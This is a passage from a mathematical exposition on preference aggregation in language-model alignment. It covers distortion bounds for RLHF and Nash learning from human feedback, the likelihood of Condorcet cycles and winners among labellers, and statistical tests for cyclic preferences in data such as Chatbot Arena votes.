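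2. The response with the highest average utility, x, has a Borda score no higher than that of y*. Bounding the score of x from below and that of y* from above gives h U(x) ≤ (β/4) U(y*) + (β/4 − h) U(μ), where U(μ) is the samples' average utility.
3. Substituting the first bound into the second gives U(x) ≤ λ² U(y*).

RLHF without a KL limit therefore has a distortion of at most λ², or 6.42 at β = 5. Gölz and colleagues also prove that its distortion can reach 3.48 at β = 5, and that for large β the worst case is at least about β, twice the distortion of NLHF.

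The construction for this lower bound has three responses. In one version at β = 5, about 2.5 per cent of users have utilities of 0.58 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Another 1.9 per cent have utilities of 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.01 for C. Everyone else values only C, at slightly more than 0.01. A ties with B, and C narrowly beats B. If nearly all the sampled responses are B, C has the highest Borda score, although A's average utility is about 3.4 times as high. A majority prefers A to C, so there is no cycle, and the amount by which RLHF exceeds λ does not depend on Condorcet cycles either.

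### Training with a KL limit

Gölz and colleagues replace the usual KL penalty with an upper limit on the divergence from the reference model, and they compare each method with the best policy within the same limit. NLHF's distortion is still λ. The proof carries over unchanged because NLHF's opponent in the game can choose any policy within the limit, including the one with the highest average utility.

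RLHF can now lose average utility by a factor that grows exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' construction for β = 10, about 0.045 per cent of users have a utility of 1 for B and 0 for A and C. All other users have 0.1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. C represents a large set of equally good responses that make up nearly all the samples in the comparison data. A and B both almost always lose to C, but B wins 0.050 per cent of the time and A only 0.035 per cent, so B gets a higher reward than A.

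The reference model gives A and B almost equally often and hardly ever gives C. With a KL limit of 1, a policy can move all its probability to A or to B, but it cannot make C common. RLHF therefore almost always gives B, whose average utility is 0.00045, while A's is 0.1, about 220 times as high. For general β, this ratio approaches e^β/(10β). About 73 per cent of choices between A and B favour A, so NLHF mostly gives A. C beats both A and B, and A beats B, so this loss also arises without a cycle.

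| Worst-case distortion | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF, with or without a KL limit | 1.08 | 2.53 | 5.00 |
| RLHF without a KL limit, at least | 1.12 | 3.48 | 8.03 |
| RLHF without a KL limit, at most | 1.17 | 6.42 | 25.0 |
| RLHF with a KL limit, at least | 1.12 | 3.48 | 220 |

Gölz and colleagues also show that any policy trained with a divergence penalty is also optimal under a limit equal to its own divergence from the reference. NLHF with a penalty therefore gets at least 1/λ of the best average utility among policies that stay at least as close to the reference. This guarantee is weak when the penalty is very strong, because a policy that never leaves the reference is compared only with itself.

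These results assume that labellers compare two independent samples. If the samples are correlated, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound at any β, while NLHF's stays at λ. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes and compares new and highly ranked language models more often than others.

### When the comparisons come from the reference model

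The exponential loss depends on C dominating the comparison data while being almost absent from the reference model. Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs when the comparison data and the reference model have the same distribution. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, ICML 2026) shows that RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps the rewards within a fixed range, then has distortion of order β, the best possible up to a constant factor.

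When the two distributions differ, let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they give to a response. In a representative range of KL strengths, Oko and colleagues find that the distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. The distortion therefore grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, and becomes exponential in β only if B does.

This fits the construction of Gölz and colleagues, where the mismatch is extreme. C has the highest reward and a utility of nearly 1 for most users, so the RLHF policy gives it as often as the KL limit allows. If the reference policy gives C with probability ε, they prove that the RLHF policy gives it with probability at most 2/log(1/ε). To keep C's contribution to average utility below e^(−β), they choose ε below exp(−2e^β). At β = 5 this threshold is about one in 10^129, and the log ratio for C is close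 to 300.

Under the standard procedure, developers sample the responses for comparison from the fine-tuned model that later serves as the reference, so the match should be close. The match may be poor if they reuse comparisons of other models' responses. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token, so small differences between two models can multiply into a large B on long responses.

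### Guarantees for groups of users

A policy can satisfy a bound on average utility and still serve one group well and another badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the policy depend on a user's groups, which could be inferred from account settings, for example. The groups may overlap, but developers must specify them in advance. With unlimited data, their algorithm achieves a distortion of at most λ in every group simultaneously, relative to the best single policy for that group.

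The algorithm searches for a policy that no fixed mixture of responses beats in much more than half of comparisons, in any group. The linear inequality then applies to each group separately. The number of comparisons needed grows logarithmically with the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If group membership carries no information about preferences, λ remains the best possible factor.

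Choosing a policy for each group can raise average utility substantially when the groups are informative about preferences. Suppose half of the users have utility 1 for A and 0 for B, and the other half have the reverse. Any policy shared by all users has an average utility of 1/2, but a policy that depends on the user's group can give everyone their favourite and reach 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per respondent and measured utility with held-out ratings. The method's distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

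### Combining cycles with preference intensity

A useful bound needs one term for the preferences that a single reward cannot express and another for what the comparisons leave out about intensity. Brodkey and colleagues supply the second term. Let R be the average over users of the utility of their own favourite response, minus the best average utility that a single policy can reach. R is zero when everyone has the same favourite. For any policy π, they prove that

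U(π*) − U(π) ≤ exploitability/h + (λ − 1) R

The proof applies the linear inequality to how far each response falls short of a user's favourite, instead of to the utilities themselves.

The first term can come from the cyclic part. If labellers compare all pairs equally often, the exploitability of the reward model's top response is at most the largest residual on the probability scale. Calling this residual C, we get

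loss in average utility ≤ C/h + (λ − 1) R

In the two-response example, C is zero and R is 0.019, so the bound is 0.0292, barely above the actual loss of 0.0290. In the rotated example, R is 1/2 and the bound is about 1, which is uninformative because utilities lie between 0 and 1. The number of Condorcet cycles cannot replace C, because the cyclic part can be large even when there are no Condorcet cycles.

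An exact formula shows why the rotated example loses nothing. Let k(t) = t/4 − [σ(t) − 1/2], the amount by which the logistic curve understates a preference of strength t. Then for any two responses,

U(i) − U(j) = (4/β) × { P(i over j) − 1/2 + average of k(β[u(i) − u(j)]) }

where the average runs over users. To check this, substitute the definition of k, and the logistic terms cancel. For A against B in the two-response example, the win-rate term is −0.0001 and the intensity term is 0.0363, so almost the whole loss comes from intensity. In the rotated example the two terms are 0.118 and −0.118. Most choices favour A, but the group that prefers B cares twice as much, and the effects cancel exactly.

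A sharper bound would therefore need the distribution of individual utility differences for each pair, or at least the average of k. One comparison per user cannot provide this. Gölz and colleagues note that many comparisons from the same user would recover that user's utilities up to a constant, but this works only if β is known. Choices reveal β multiplied by the utility difference, so a user who chooses carefully looks the same as one who cares a lot. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that all users have the same β and a common utility scale.

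People can also exaggerate when asked directly how much they care. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies methods in which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, so average utility depends on the average of people's weights, including how large they are. One of the methods it proves safe from misreporting counts only which option each person prefers in each choice, which again discards how much they care.

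## How frequent and how large cycles are in random populations

Liu and colleagues needed to show that cycles are common, not just possible, to argue that reward models fail in practice. They studied m labellers who each rank the same n responses at random, and proved that some cycle becomes almost certain as n grows. Here P(i over j) means the share of labellers who rank i above j. Whether a cycle exists is a poor guide to how large the gaps are.

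### Some cycle is almost certain

Liu and colleagues use two models of random rankings. In the first, called impartial culture, each labeller independently picks one of the n! possible rankings uniformly at random. The second, the Luce model, gives each response i a positive weight λ(i). A labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If all the weights are equal, the Luce model reduces to impartial culture.

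For three or more labellers, they prove that

probability of a Condorcet cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂ n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Under impartial culture, the same constants work for any number of labellers. For the Luce model, the proof requires all the weights to lie between two positive numbers A and B, and the constants depend on A, B and m.

The proof splits the responses into separate groups of three. Under both models, a labeller's order within one group is independent of their order within another. This holds for the Luce model because it is equivalent to a race in which each response i finishes after an independent, exponentially distributed time with rate λ(i), and the labeller ranks the responses in order of finishing. Separate groups have no finishing times in common.

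With three labellers, a group of three responses is cyclic only if one labeller ranks them ABC, another BCA and the third CAB, or if the three labellers hold the reverses of those rankings, one each. These cases make up 12 of the 216 possible combinations, so under impartial culture the probability is 1/18. If n responses are split into separate groups of three, the probability that no group is cyclic is (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. The probability of a cycle is therefore above 90 per cent once there are 123 responses. For nine responses this method gives a lower bound of only 16 per cent, but the true probability is higher because the method ignores cycles among responses from different groups.

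Panels of four need a separate argument, because four labellers cannot produce a cyclic triangle. Each of the triangle's three majorities would need three labellers, which makes nine agreements in total, but each ranking agrees with at most two of the majorities, so four labellers supply at most eight. Four labellers can produce a cycle of four responses if each holds a different rotation of the same ranking. The probability of this is 1/2,304 for each group of four responses, so by the same argument about 21,000 responses guarantee a 90 per cent chance of a cycle. For five or more labellers, the central limit theorem shows that the probability that a given group of three responses forms a cycle stays above a fixed positive number however large the panel is.

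The constants for the Luce model are much weaker. A labeller holds any particular ranking of three responses with probability at least A²/(6B²). The proof uses one assignment of rankings to labellers that produces a cycle, and this assignment occurs with probability at least (A²/(6B²))^m. With eleven labellers and equal weights, the bound guarantees a 90 per cent chance of a cycle only once there are about 2.5 billion responses. The true probability that a group of three responses forms a cycle is about 8 per cent in this case, so 84 responses are enough.

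### Most triangles are not cyclic

The expected share of cyclic triangles equals the probability that any given triangle is cyclic, so it does not depend on n. With three labellers under impartial culture, it is 1/18, or 5.6 per cent.

For very large panels we can calculate it from the normal distribution. Take the three arrows of a triangle and let each labeller score 1 or 0 for agreeing or disagreeing with each. These scores have variance 1/4, and any two of them have covariance −1/12, so their correlation is −1/3. The panel's three preference probabilities, minus one half, are then approximately normal with the same correlation. The probability that all three have the same sign is

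1/4 − (3/(2π)) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.0877

Georges-Théodule Guilbaud published this limit in 1952, in an equivalent form that Monjardet quotes in *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper*. If a fair coin decided each majority separately, a quarter of triangles would be cyclic. The share is much lower here because each labeller's ranking is consistent.

Ten responses form 120 triangles, of which at most 40 can be cyclic. The expected number of cyclic triangles is 6.7 for three labellers and 10.5 for a very large panel. As the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one, but the expected share of cyclic triangles stays below 9 per cent.

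The share of majorities that a reward must contradict does not fall to zero either. The feedback arc set number F is at least d/(n − 2), where d is the number of cyclic triangles, so F averages at least 1.9 per cent of all pairs for three labellers and at least 2.9 per cent for a very large panel. With three labellers, a reward that copies one labeller's ranking contradicts a majority only when the other two both disagree with that labeller. This happens on a quarter of pairs on average, which is therefore an upper bound on the average share.

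### How large the gap is

The cyclic part of the preference probabilities shrinks as the panel grows. A consistent ranking has a cycle sum of 1/2 or −1/2 around every triangle, once one half has been subtracted from each probability. Under impartial culture the two values are equally likely, since three of the six rankings of three responses give each. The panel's cycle sum S is the average of m independent values of this kind, so

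average of S² = 1/(4m)

Putting this into the triangle formula, in place of the maximum of 1/4, gives

expected mean squared gap per pair = (n − 2)/(12nm)

This mean squared gap is the largest that people with consistent rankings can produce, divided by the number of labellers. For ten responses, the root-mean-square gap is about 15 percentage points with three labellers, 2.6 points with 100 and 0.8 points with 1,000. Adding responses barely changes the root-mean-square gap. With 1,000 labellers, it never exceeds 0.92 points, even though a cycle is almost certain when there are many responses.

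The loss in predicting choices also shrinks as the number of labellers grows. When majorities are close to even, the log-odds are about 4(P(i over j) − 1/2), so the one-eighth law gives an expected excess cross-entropy of about (n − 2)/(6nm). For ten responses and 100 labellers, that is 0.0013 nats per comparison. Majorities also become narrower. With 1,000 labellers, the probability that any majority among ten responses exceeds 56 per cent is at most 7 per cent, by a standard bound on averages of independent choices.

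The number of contradicted majorities behaves differently. P(i over j) − 1/2 has an average square of 1/(4m), so the cyclic part accounts for a fraction (n − 2)/(3n) of the expected squared total, whatever the size of the panel. In a large panel, the score difference and the cyclic part of a pair are approximately independent normal variables. The fitted reward, which ranks responses by Borda score, contradicts the majority when the cyclic part has the opposite sign to the score difference and is larger. The probability of this is

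(1/π) × arctan √[ (n − 2)/(2n + 2) ]

which is 11 per cent for three responses, 17 per cent for ten, and close to 20 per cent for very many. With a million labellers, the fit would still contradict about one majority in six among ten responses, but those majorities would typically be within a tenth of a percentage point of an even split.

### How often one response beats all the others

A cycle matters less to a trained policy when there is also a Condorcet winner, so Liu and colleagues calculated how often one exists. For a fixed number of labellers m ≥ 3, under impartial culture and under the Luce model with bounded weights, they prove that

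probability of a Condorcet winner ≈ n^(1 − m/l), where l = m/2 rounded up

up to a constant and powers of log n. The exponent is −1/2 for three labellers, −2/3 for five and −1 for any even number. Even panels do worse because a tie is enough to stop a response from being the winner.

The race description explains the exponent. A response is the Condorcet winner if no rival finishes ahead of it for l or more labellers. Suppose a response finishes at about time x for every labeller, where x is small. A given rival finishes earlier for l particular labellers with probability of order x^l, so about n × x^l rivals do. The response therefore has a reasonable chance of winning only if x is at most of order n^(−1/l). It finishes that early for all m labellers with probability of order n^(−m/l). Any of the n responses could do this, so the probability that there is a Condorcet winner is of order n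 × n^(−m/l) = n^(1 − m/l).

This outline is essentially the proof of the lower bound. For the upper bound, Liu and colleagues must also rule out responses that some labellers rank near the top and others do not. For each response, they count the rivals that each labeller places above it and multiply the l largest counts. If the product is well above n^(l − 1), some rival almost certainly appears in all l of the corresponding sets and prevents the response from being the winner. If the product is smaller, the response must have ranked unusually high across the whole panel, which has probability of order n^(−m/l), up to logarithmic factors.

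Their explicit upper bound is so loose that, for three labellers and equal weights, it falls below one only when n exceeds about 10^30. Their simulations are better evidence for realistic sizes. These used a million trials for each setting, with three to six labellers, 100 to 400 responses and one response weighted up to 1.65 times as heavily as the rest. That response's win frequency followed the predicted rate.

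For impartial culture and an odd number of labellers, Sauermann (2022) had already found the exact rate, including the constant, in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*. With three labellers and n responses, the probability of a Condorcet winner is close to 2.78/√n, or about 28 per cent for 100 responses and 2.8 per cent for 10,000. Liu and colleagues extend the rate to unequal weights. They also show that the probability still tends to zero when some labellers have arbitrary rankings, as long as more than half of the panel follows the Luce model. In odd panels, the labellers who follow the model must outnumber the rest by at least two.

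These limits apply to a fixed panel as the number of responses grows. With few responses and many labellers, a Condorcet winner usually exists. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) derives the limit for any fixed number of responses, as the probability that several correlated normal variables are all positive. For three responses the limit is 91.2 per cent, and the paper reports that this is a very accurate approximation for odd panels of moderate size. For seven responses it is at least 63 per cent, according to a result by Fishburn cited in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015).

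Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when both numbers grow. Pittel (2025), in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*, answers part of this question for impartial culture. If the number of labellers grows faster than n⁴, the probability of a winner is at most of order

√(log n) × log log n / n + n²/√m

which still tends to zero. Under impartial culture, then, a very large panel does not produce a winner. Each pair is exactly even in the population from which the labellers come, so chance decides every majority, however many people vote.

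### The Luce model has a perfect reward

The Luce model allows some responses to be better than others, and this changes what happens in large panels. In the race description, response i finishes before response j with probability

∫ λ(i) exp(−λ(i)t) × exp(−λ(j)t) dt = λ(i) / [λ(i) + λ(j)]

where the integral runs over all finishing times t from zero to infinity. This is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula with rewards r(i) = log λ(i).

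A Bradley-Terry reward therefore fits every preference probability in the population from which the labellers come, and that population has no Condorcet cycles. Liu and colleagues' formula for the probability of a ranking is the usual formula of the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to choices among several options. They warn in a footnote against confusing their model with Plackett-Luce, but the pairwise probabilities follow from the formula whatever the model is called.

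The cycles in their theorem therefore arise because the panel is small relative to the number of responses. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, the panel's majorities match the population's once the number of labellers, m, is large enough, and the cycles disappear. Suppose ten responses have weights that fall by a factor of 1.5 from one to the next, so that the closest pairs split 60 to 40. A cycle requires the panel's majority to differ from the population's on at least one of the 45 pairs, which has probability at most 45 × exp(−2m × 0.1²). This bound falls below 5 per cent at about 340 labellers.

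The theorem takes the limit in the other order, with the panel size fixed and the number of responses growing. If all the weights lie between A and B, they get closer together as responses are added. Among 100 responses whose weights differ by at most a factor of two, some pair is so close that the higher-weighted response is preferred no more than 50.2 per cent of the time. A panel of fixed size gets some comparisons this close wrong, and with enough responses these errors form cycles.

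How much this weakens the impossibility claim depends on whose preferences the reward should represent. If three people choose among a hundred options for themselves, their cycles are real and no reward agrees with all their majorities. The expected gap for such a panel is also large, about 16 percentage points under impartial culture. If the labellers are a sample from a wider public that follows the Luce model, their cycles are sampling error. A reward fitted to enough labels from that public converges to log λ(i), which is correct for every pair.

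Liu and colleagues justify a fixed m by noting that developers have finitely many labellers, while a language model can write endless responses. This describes the data accurately, but it does not follow that the model should be aligned to those labellers in particular. They also acknowledge that labellers rank only a few responses in practice. None of this affects their result that rewards fail exactly when preferences contain a cycle, because that result does not depend on any random model.

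The same objection applies to their positive result about Nash learning from human feedback. They argue that a Condorcet winner is unlikely, so this method will usually mix several responses and preserve minority preferences. But in a Luce population where a single response has the highest weight, that response is the Condorcet winner. Without a KL penalty, training on the population's preference probabilities then gives a policy that always produces that response, as reward-based training does.

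### Disagreement that more labellers do not remove

Cycles survive in large panels when the population itself has them. The calculation for impartial culture extends to any population of people with consistent rankings. Let G be the population's mean squared gap per pair on the probability scale, and let W = (n − 2)/(12n) be the largest value G can take. For m labellers drawn at random,

expected mean squared gap = G + (W − G)/m

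Let S₀ be the population's cycle sum around a triangle. Each labeller's cycle sum is 1/2 or −1/2 with mean S₀, so its variance is 1/4 − S₀². The mean square of the average over m labellers is therefore S₀² + (1/4 − S₀²)/m, and the triangle formula turns these terms into G and W. The term divided by m is sampling error, and G stays the same however many labellers there are.

Impartial culture has G = 0. A population split equally among the n rotations of one ranking is at the other extreme, with G = W, so the gap is as large as possible in every panel. Sauermann proved that this population also gives the lowest possible probability of a Condorcet winner, for any number of responses and any odd number of labellers. This refutes the social choice theorist William Gehrlein's claim that impartial culture is the worst case.

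A response ranks above its predecessor in the circle only in the rotation that starts with that response. To beat its predecessor, it must therefore be the first choice of more than half of the labellers, and it then beats every other response too. With n responses, the probability of a winner is therefore n times the probability that more than half of the labellers hold one particular rotation. For ten responses, the probability of a winner is 28 per cent with three labellers and 0.3 per cent with eleven. For any fixed n of at least three, it falls exponentially as labellers are added.

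The table compares this population with the two random models for three responses. The Luce weights are 4, 2 and 1. The reported gap is the square root of the expected mean squared gap on the probability scale.

| Population | Cycle, 3 labellers | Cycle, 101 labellers | Cycle, limit | Gap, 3 labellers | Gap, 101 labellers | Gap, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 5.6% | 8.7% | 8.8% | 0.096 | 0.017 | 0 |
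| Luce model | 2.5% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0.097 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Three rotations | 22% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The Luce model's remaining 0.011 comes from measuring on the probability scale, where even Bradley-Terry preferences are not exact score differences. On the log-odds scale, the limit is zero.

With three labellers, the gap for impartial culture is more than half as large as for the rotations and almost the same as for the Luce model. The gap in a small panel is therefore weak evidence of which kind of population the panel came from. If the same m labellers rank all the responses, solving the formula for G gives an estimate that corrects for sampling error, (m × measured gap − W)/(m − 1), where the measured gap is the panel's mean squared gap.

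Populations between these extremes can also have cycles that persist. Liu and colleagues divided a population at random among the six rankings of three responses, with every division equally likely, and found a cycle in about 6 per cent of cases. Cycles are more common in a large panel under impartial culture, but these ones exist in the population itself, so adding labellers would only confirm them. The expected squared gap in such a population is W/7, the same as for seven labellers under impartial culture, and it does not shrink as more labellers are added.

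A small amount of structure in the population is enough to produce a cycle. Suppose a tenth of the population is split equally among the three rotations and everyone else ranks the responses uniformly at random. Each majority around the cycle is then 51.7 per cent, so the rankings from a large enough panel will almost always contain the cycle. The gap is only 0.017, a tenth of its maximum. Impartial culture produces a gap of the same size with 101 labellers, although only 8.7 per cent of panels have a cycle.

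Other kinds of structure make cycles less common. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* calls impartial culture highly unrealistic and cites simulations by Brandt and Seedig that use a spatial model, in which people prefer the options closest to their own position. Such models are common in political science. With 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed in 98 per cent of cases with three options and 59 per cent with fifty.

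## Measuring the gap in real comparison data

Most preference datasets cannot show whether preferences contain cycles, because in the usual procedure that Xiao and colleagues describe, each prompt has two responses and at most one label. To estimate the gap for a prompt, developers need at least three responses, comparisons that form a loop, and several labels on each pair.

Even data with many responses per prompt can be unsuitable for measuring the gap. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions. Nearly all come from a dataset built from Reddit and Stack Exchange, which counts one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has a higher score. The comparisons from that dataset cannot contain a Condorcet cycle, because each comment's score would have to exceed the next one's all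 the way around the loop. Preferences derived from average ratings cannot contain cycles either.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses a dataset of jokes that has a better design. Each of the 4,030 jokes appears in 14 pairs, and five people judge each pair. The resulting 28,210 pairs leave 24,181 dimensions for the cyclic part, although five labels give only a rough estimate of each preference probability.

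### Estimating the cyclic share

Random error alone makes estimated log-odds inconsistent, so the measured cyclic part is above zero even when a Bradley-Terry reward fits the population perfectly. Xing handles this by comparing the measured value with simulations:

1. Draw the graph of compared pairs, drop pairs with too few labels, and keep the largest connected set of items.
2. Estimate each log-odds as log[(wins + ½)/(losses + ½)]. The added halves keep the estimate finite when all labels agree.
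3. Weight each pair by its share of the labels, subtract the least-squares reward differences, and calculate the cyclic share.
4. Fit a Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood. Use its predictions to simulate new labels, with the same number on each pair as in the data, and recalculate the cyclic share. Repeat this many times.
5. The p-value is the fraction of simulated shares at least as large as the measured one.

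The fit in step 4 has finite rewards only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. Chawla and colleagues checked this for votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should sacrifice. Of 60 kinds of pedestrian, 54 formed a group connected in this way. A single vote counts as a win here, so such a group can form even if the majorities don't cycle.

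A short calculation shows how much noise to expect. Near an even split, a log-odds estimated from n labels has a variance of about 4/n. If the dataset has N labels in total, the pair's weight is n/N, so its weighted variance is 4/N for any n. The noise is therefore spread evenly over all dimensions, and with D dimensions in the cyclic part,

expected squared cyclic part from noise ≈ 4D/N

As before, D = E − m + 1, where E is the number of compared pairs and m is the number of connected items. Lopsided pairs add somewhat more noise, and the simulations include this effect.

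### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Xing applied this procedure to 57,477 votes on 64 language models from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. Xing removed ties, which made up 31 per cent of the votes, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 of the 496 possible pairs among 32 models. The cyclic part has 43 dimensions.

The cyclic share was 4.2 per cent. In 2,000 simulations from the fitted Bradley-Terry model, noise alone produced an average share of 2.5 per cent, and the share exceeded 3.5 per cent in only one simulation in twenty. The observed share therefore had a p-value of 0.008. A likelihood-ratio test comparing the fitted model with one that gives each pair its own probability produced a statistic of 70.6, compared with about 43 expected from noise (p = 0.007). A single score per model is unlikely to explain these votes.

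The best scores lose only 0.0034 bits per comparison. This equals 0.0024 nats, the likelihood-ratio statistic divided by twice the number of votes. Noise alone would be expected to contribute 43 to the statistic, and subtracting this before dividing leaves 0.0009 nats, or about 0.0013 bits, which is Xing's corrected figure. The loss in the three-ranking example is about 60 times this corrected loss. By the one-eighth law, the corrected loss corresponds to a root-mean-square cyclic part of about 0.09 in log-odds, which shifts an evenly split pair by roughly two percentage points.

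The study does not identify any particular cycle. The largest triangle sum was about three standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable given how many triangles Xing examined. With an average of 203 votes per pair, a triangle's cycle sum has a standard error of about 0.24, and a cyclic part of 0.09 on each pair would give a sum of only about 0.26, so the excess is visible only when all the loops are tested together. The excess also does not establish that any majorities form a Condorcet cycle.

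The result holds when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). When ties count as half a win for each side, the p-value rises to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the excess is no longer significant once sparsely compared pairs are added. Xing attributes this to dilution by uninformative votes. Counting ties this way shrinks small log-odds by the share of ties, about 31 per cent on average. If the simulations still treat every vote as a full win or loss, they also overstate the noise, because half-wins vary less.

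The study compares language models rather than individual responses, which is its most important limitation for reward modelling. Each preference probability averages over many prompts and voters, and the platform chose which models to compare. The study shows that a leaderboard with one number per model does not fully capture the preferences in the data. A reward model scores each response to each prompt separately, so its error could be larger or smaller than the leaderboard's.

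### How many labels a test needs

The noise formula also gives a rough sample size. Multiply the measured squared cyclic part by N/4. If the true cyclic part is zero, the result follows approximately a chi-square distribution, with mean D and standard deviation √(2D). A true cyclic part of root-mean-square size C adds NC²/4. When D is a few dozen, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate detects this about four times in five if the addition is about three standard deviations. The number of labels needed is therefore

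N ≈ 12 √(2D) / C²

For the Arena data, the smallest C that meets this condition is about 0.09, the same as the estimated effect. A much smaller dataset would probably have missed this effect, so a non-significant result from a few thousand votes is weak evidence that a single score is enough.

If labellers compare every pair of n responses k times, the smallest detectable C is about 5/√(kn). For ten responses and ten labels per pair, that is roughly 0.5, or 12 percentage points near an even split. Such a test would detect the three-ranking cycle but miss an effect as small as the one on Chatbot Arena.

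To combine evidence from many prompts without averaging their preferences, developers can fit separate rewards for each prompt, then add up the squared cyclic parts and add up the dimensions. With 1,000 prompts, three responses to each and ten labels on every pair (30 per prompt), the 30,000 labels could detect a cyclic part of about 0.13, or three percentage points. This would measure the error that matters for a reward model. By contrast, confirming that a single triangle of 51 per cent majorities has a nonzero cycle sum takes about 6,500 labels on each of its three pairs.

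### Cycles from pooling prompts

Averaging over prompts can create a cycle that no individual prompt contains. Suppose everyone ranks three language models A > B > C on coding prompts, B > C > A on writing prompts and C > A > B on mathematics prompts. If the three kinds of prompt are equally common, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons, so giving each model a single score cannot match all three majorities. But a reward model that takes the prompt as input can rank every set of responses correctly.

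Averaging can also hide cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare 20 models' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test set. For the sets of three models they examined, its preferences were non-transitive on 4 to 8.5 per cent of instructions. When they averaged over all the instructions, they found no cycle among the 20 models. A few cycles appeared when they asked for each judgement only once, with the answers in random order.

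The averages were still not fully consistent with a single score. The ranking of the other models depended on whether the common opponent was Llama-3-70B or Claude-3-Opus. Comparing every pair and fitting a Bradley-Terry model raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent.

### Cycles from pooling people

Whether the labels on a single prompt form a cycle can depend on whether one person or several people provide them. In the three-ranking example, one person who labels all three pairs never produces a cycle. If a different random person labels each pair, the labels form a cycle one third of the time. Collecting labels both ways would therefore distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in one person's choices.

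Some cycles would appear among labels from different people even if a Bradley-Terry reward fitted the population exactly. For each pair in a triangle, let v be P(i over j) × P(j over i). Two independent labels on the pair disagree with probability 2v. If each pair gets one independent label, then

probability that the three labels form a cycle = 2 √(v₁v₂v₃) × cosh(S/2)

where S is the cycle sum. To derive this, let x and y be the probabilities of a cycle in each direction. Their product is v₁v₂v₃ and their ratio is exp(S), which together determine x + y. The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, is smallest at S = 0, where it equals one. A nonzero cycle sum in either direction therefore makes cyclic labels more common.

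Under the Bradley-Terry model, S is zero and no v exceeds 1/4, so the probability of a cyclic triangle is at most the average of the three v's. The expected share of cyclic triangles therefore cannot exceed half the rate at which repeated labels disagree. Researchers can test this with only two independent labels per pair by averaging over many prompts. In the three-ranking example, one third of label triples are cyclic but half the disagreement rate is only 22 per cent, so the test would reject the model. Smaller departures from the model can easily stay below the limit.

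*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites 65.7 per cent agreement between annotators for AlpacaEval. If two random annotators disagree on about a third of pairs, a Bradley-Terry population could produce cycles in up to 17 per cent of triples. A cycle rate below 17 per cent would therefore not show that a scalar reward is inadequate.

Agreement rates cannot replace a test of loops, because they ignore which option each majority prefers. In the three-ranking example, two thirds prefer C to A. If two thirds preferred A to C instead, the agreement rate would be the same, but the cyclic part would fall by two thirds and the Condorcet cycle would disappear.

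Pooling choices from people who all agree on the order can also produce a large cyclic part. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The log-odds of a correct choice rose by 0.45 per unit of difference in quality for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive. Suppose three bars have qualities 2, 1 and 0, the most sensitive participant compares the second with the third, and the least sensitive makes the other two comparisons. Both participants favour the better bar in every pair, but the cycle sum is 0.45 + 2.70 − 0.90 = 2.25, slightly more than in the three-ranking example. If the three comparisons are equally frequent, the fitted reward ranks the second-best bar first.

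Response times could help identify this problem. In the same experiment, a choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference between the bars (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. Xing suggests that annotation platforms release the decision times they already record. However, a perceptual task is only an indirect guide to how people judge answers.

Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models to people's votes on moral dilemmas in the Moral Machine, so that each vote could follow one of several sets of scores. The effective number of sets was 2.57, where 1 would mean that a single set accounts for all the votes. This suggests that people apply different orderings, as in the three-ranking example. The result does not give a rate of Condorcet cycles, because majority preferences can still be transitive when orderings differ.

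### Cycles within one judge

A single judge can also be intransitive, for example by comparing responses on several criteria and choosing the one that wins on most of them. If three criteria rank the responses as the three groups do in the three-ranking example, the judge's choices form the same cycle. Researchers have measured intransitivity in single judges most extensively in language models, which developers often use in place of human judges.

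The share of cyclic triples in real data can be compared with the share that random error alone would produce. If a judge has a fixed ranking but gives the wrong answer on each pair independently with probability e, a share e(1 − e) of triples will be cyclic on average. An error rate of 5 per cent produces cycles in almost 5 per cent of triples, and answering at random (e = 0.5) produces them in 25 per cent.

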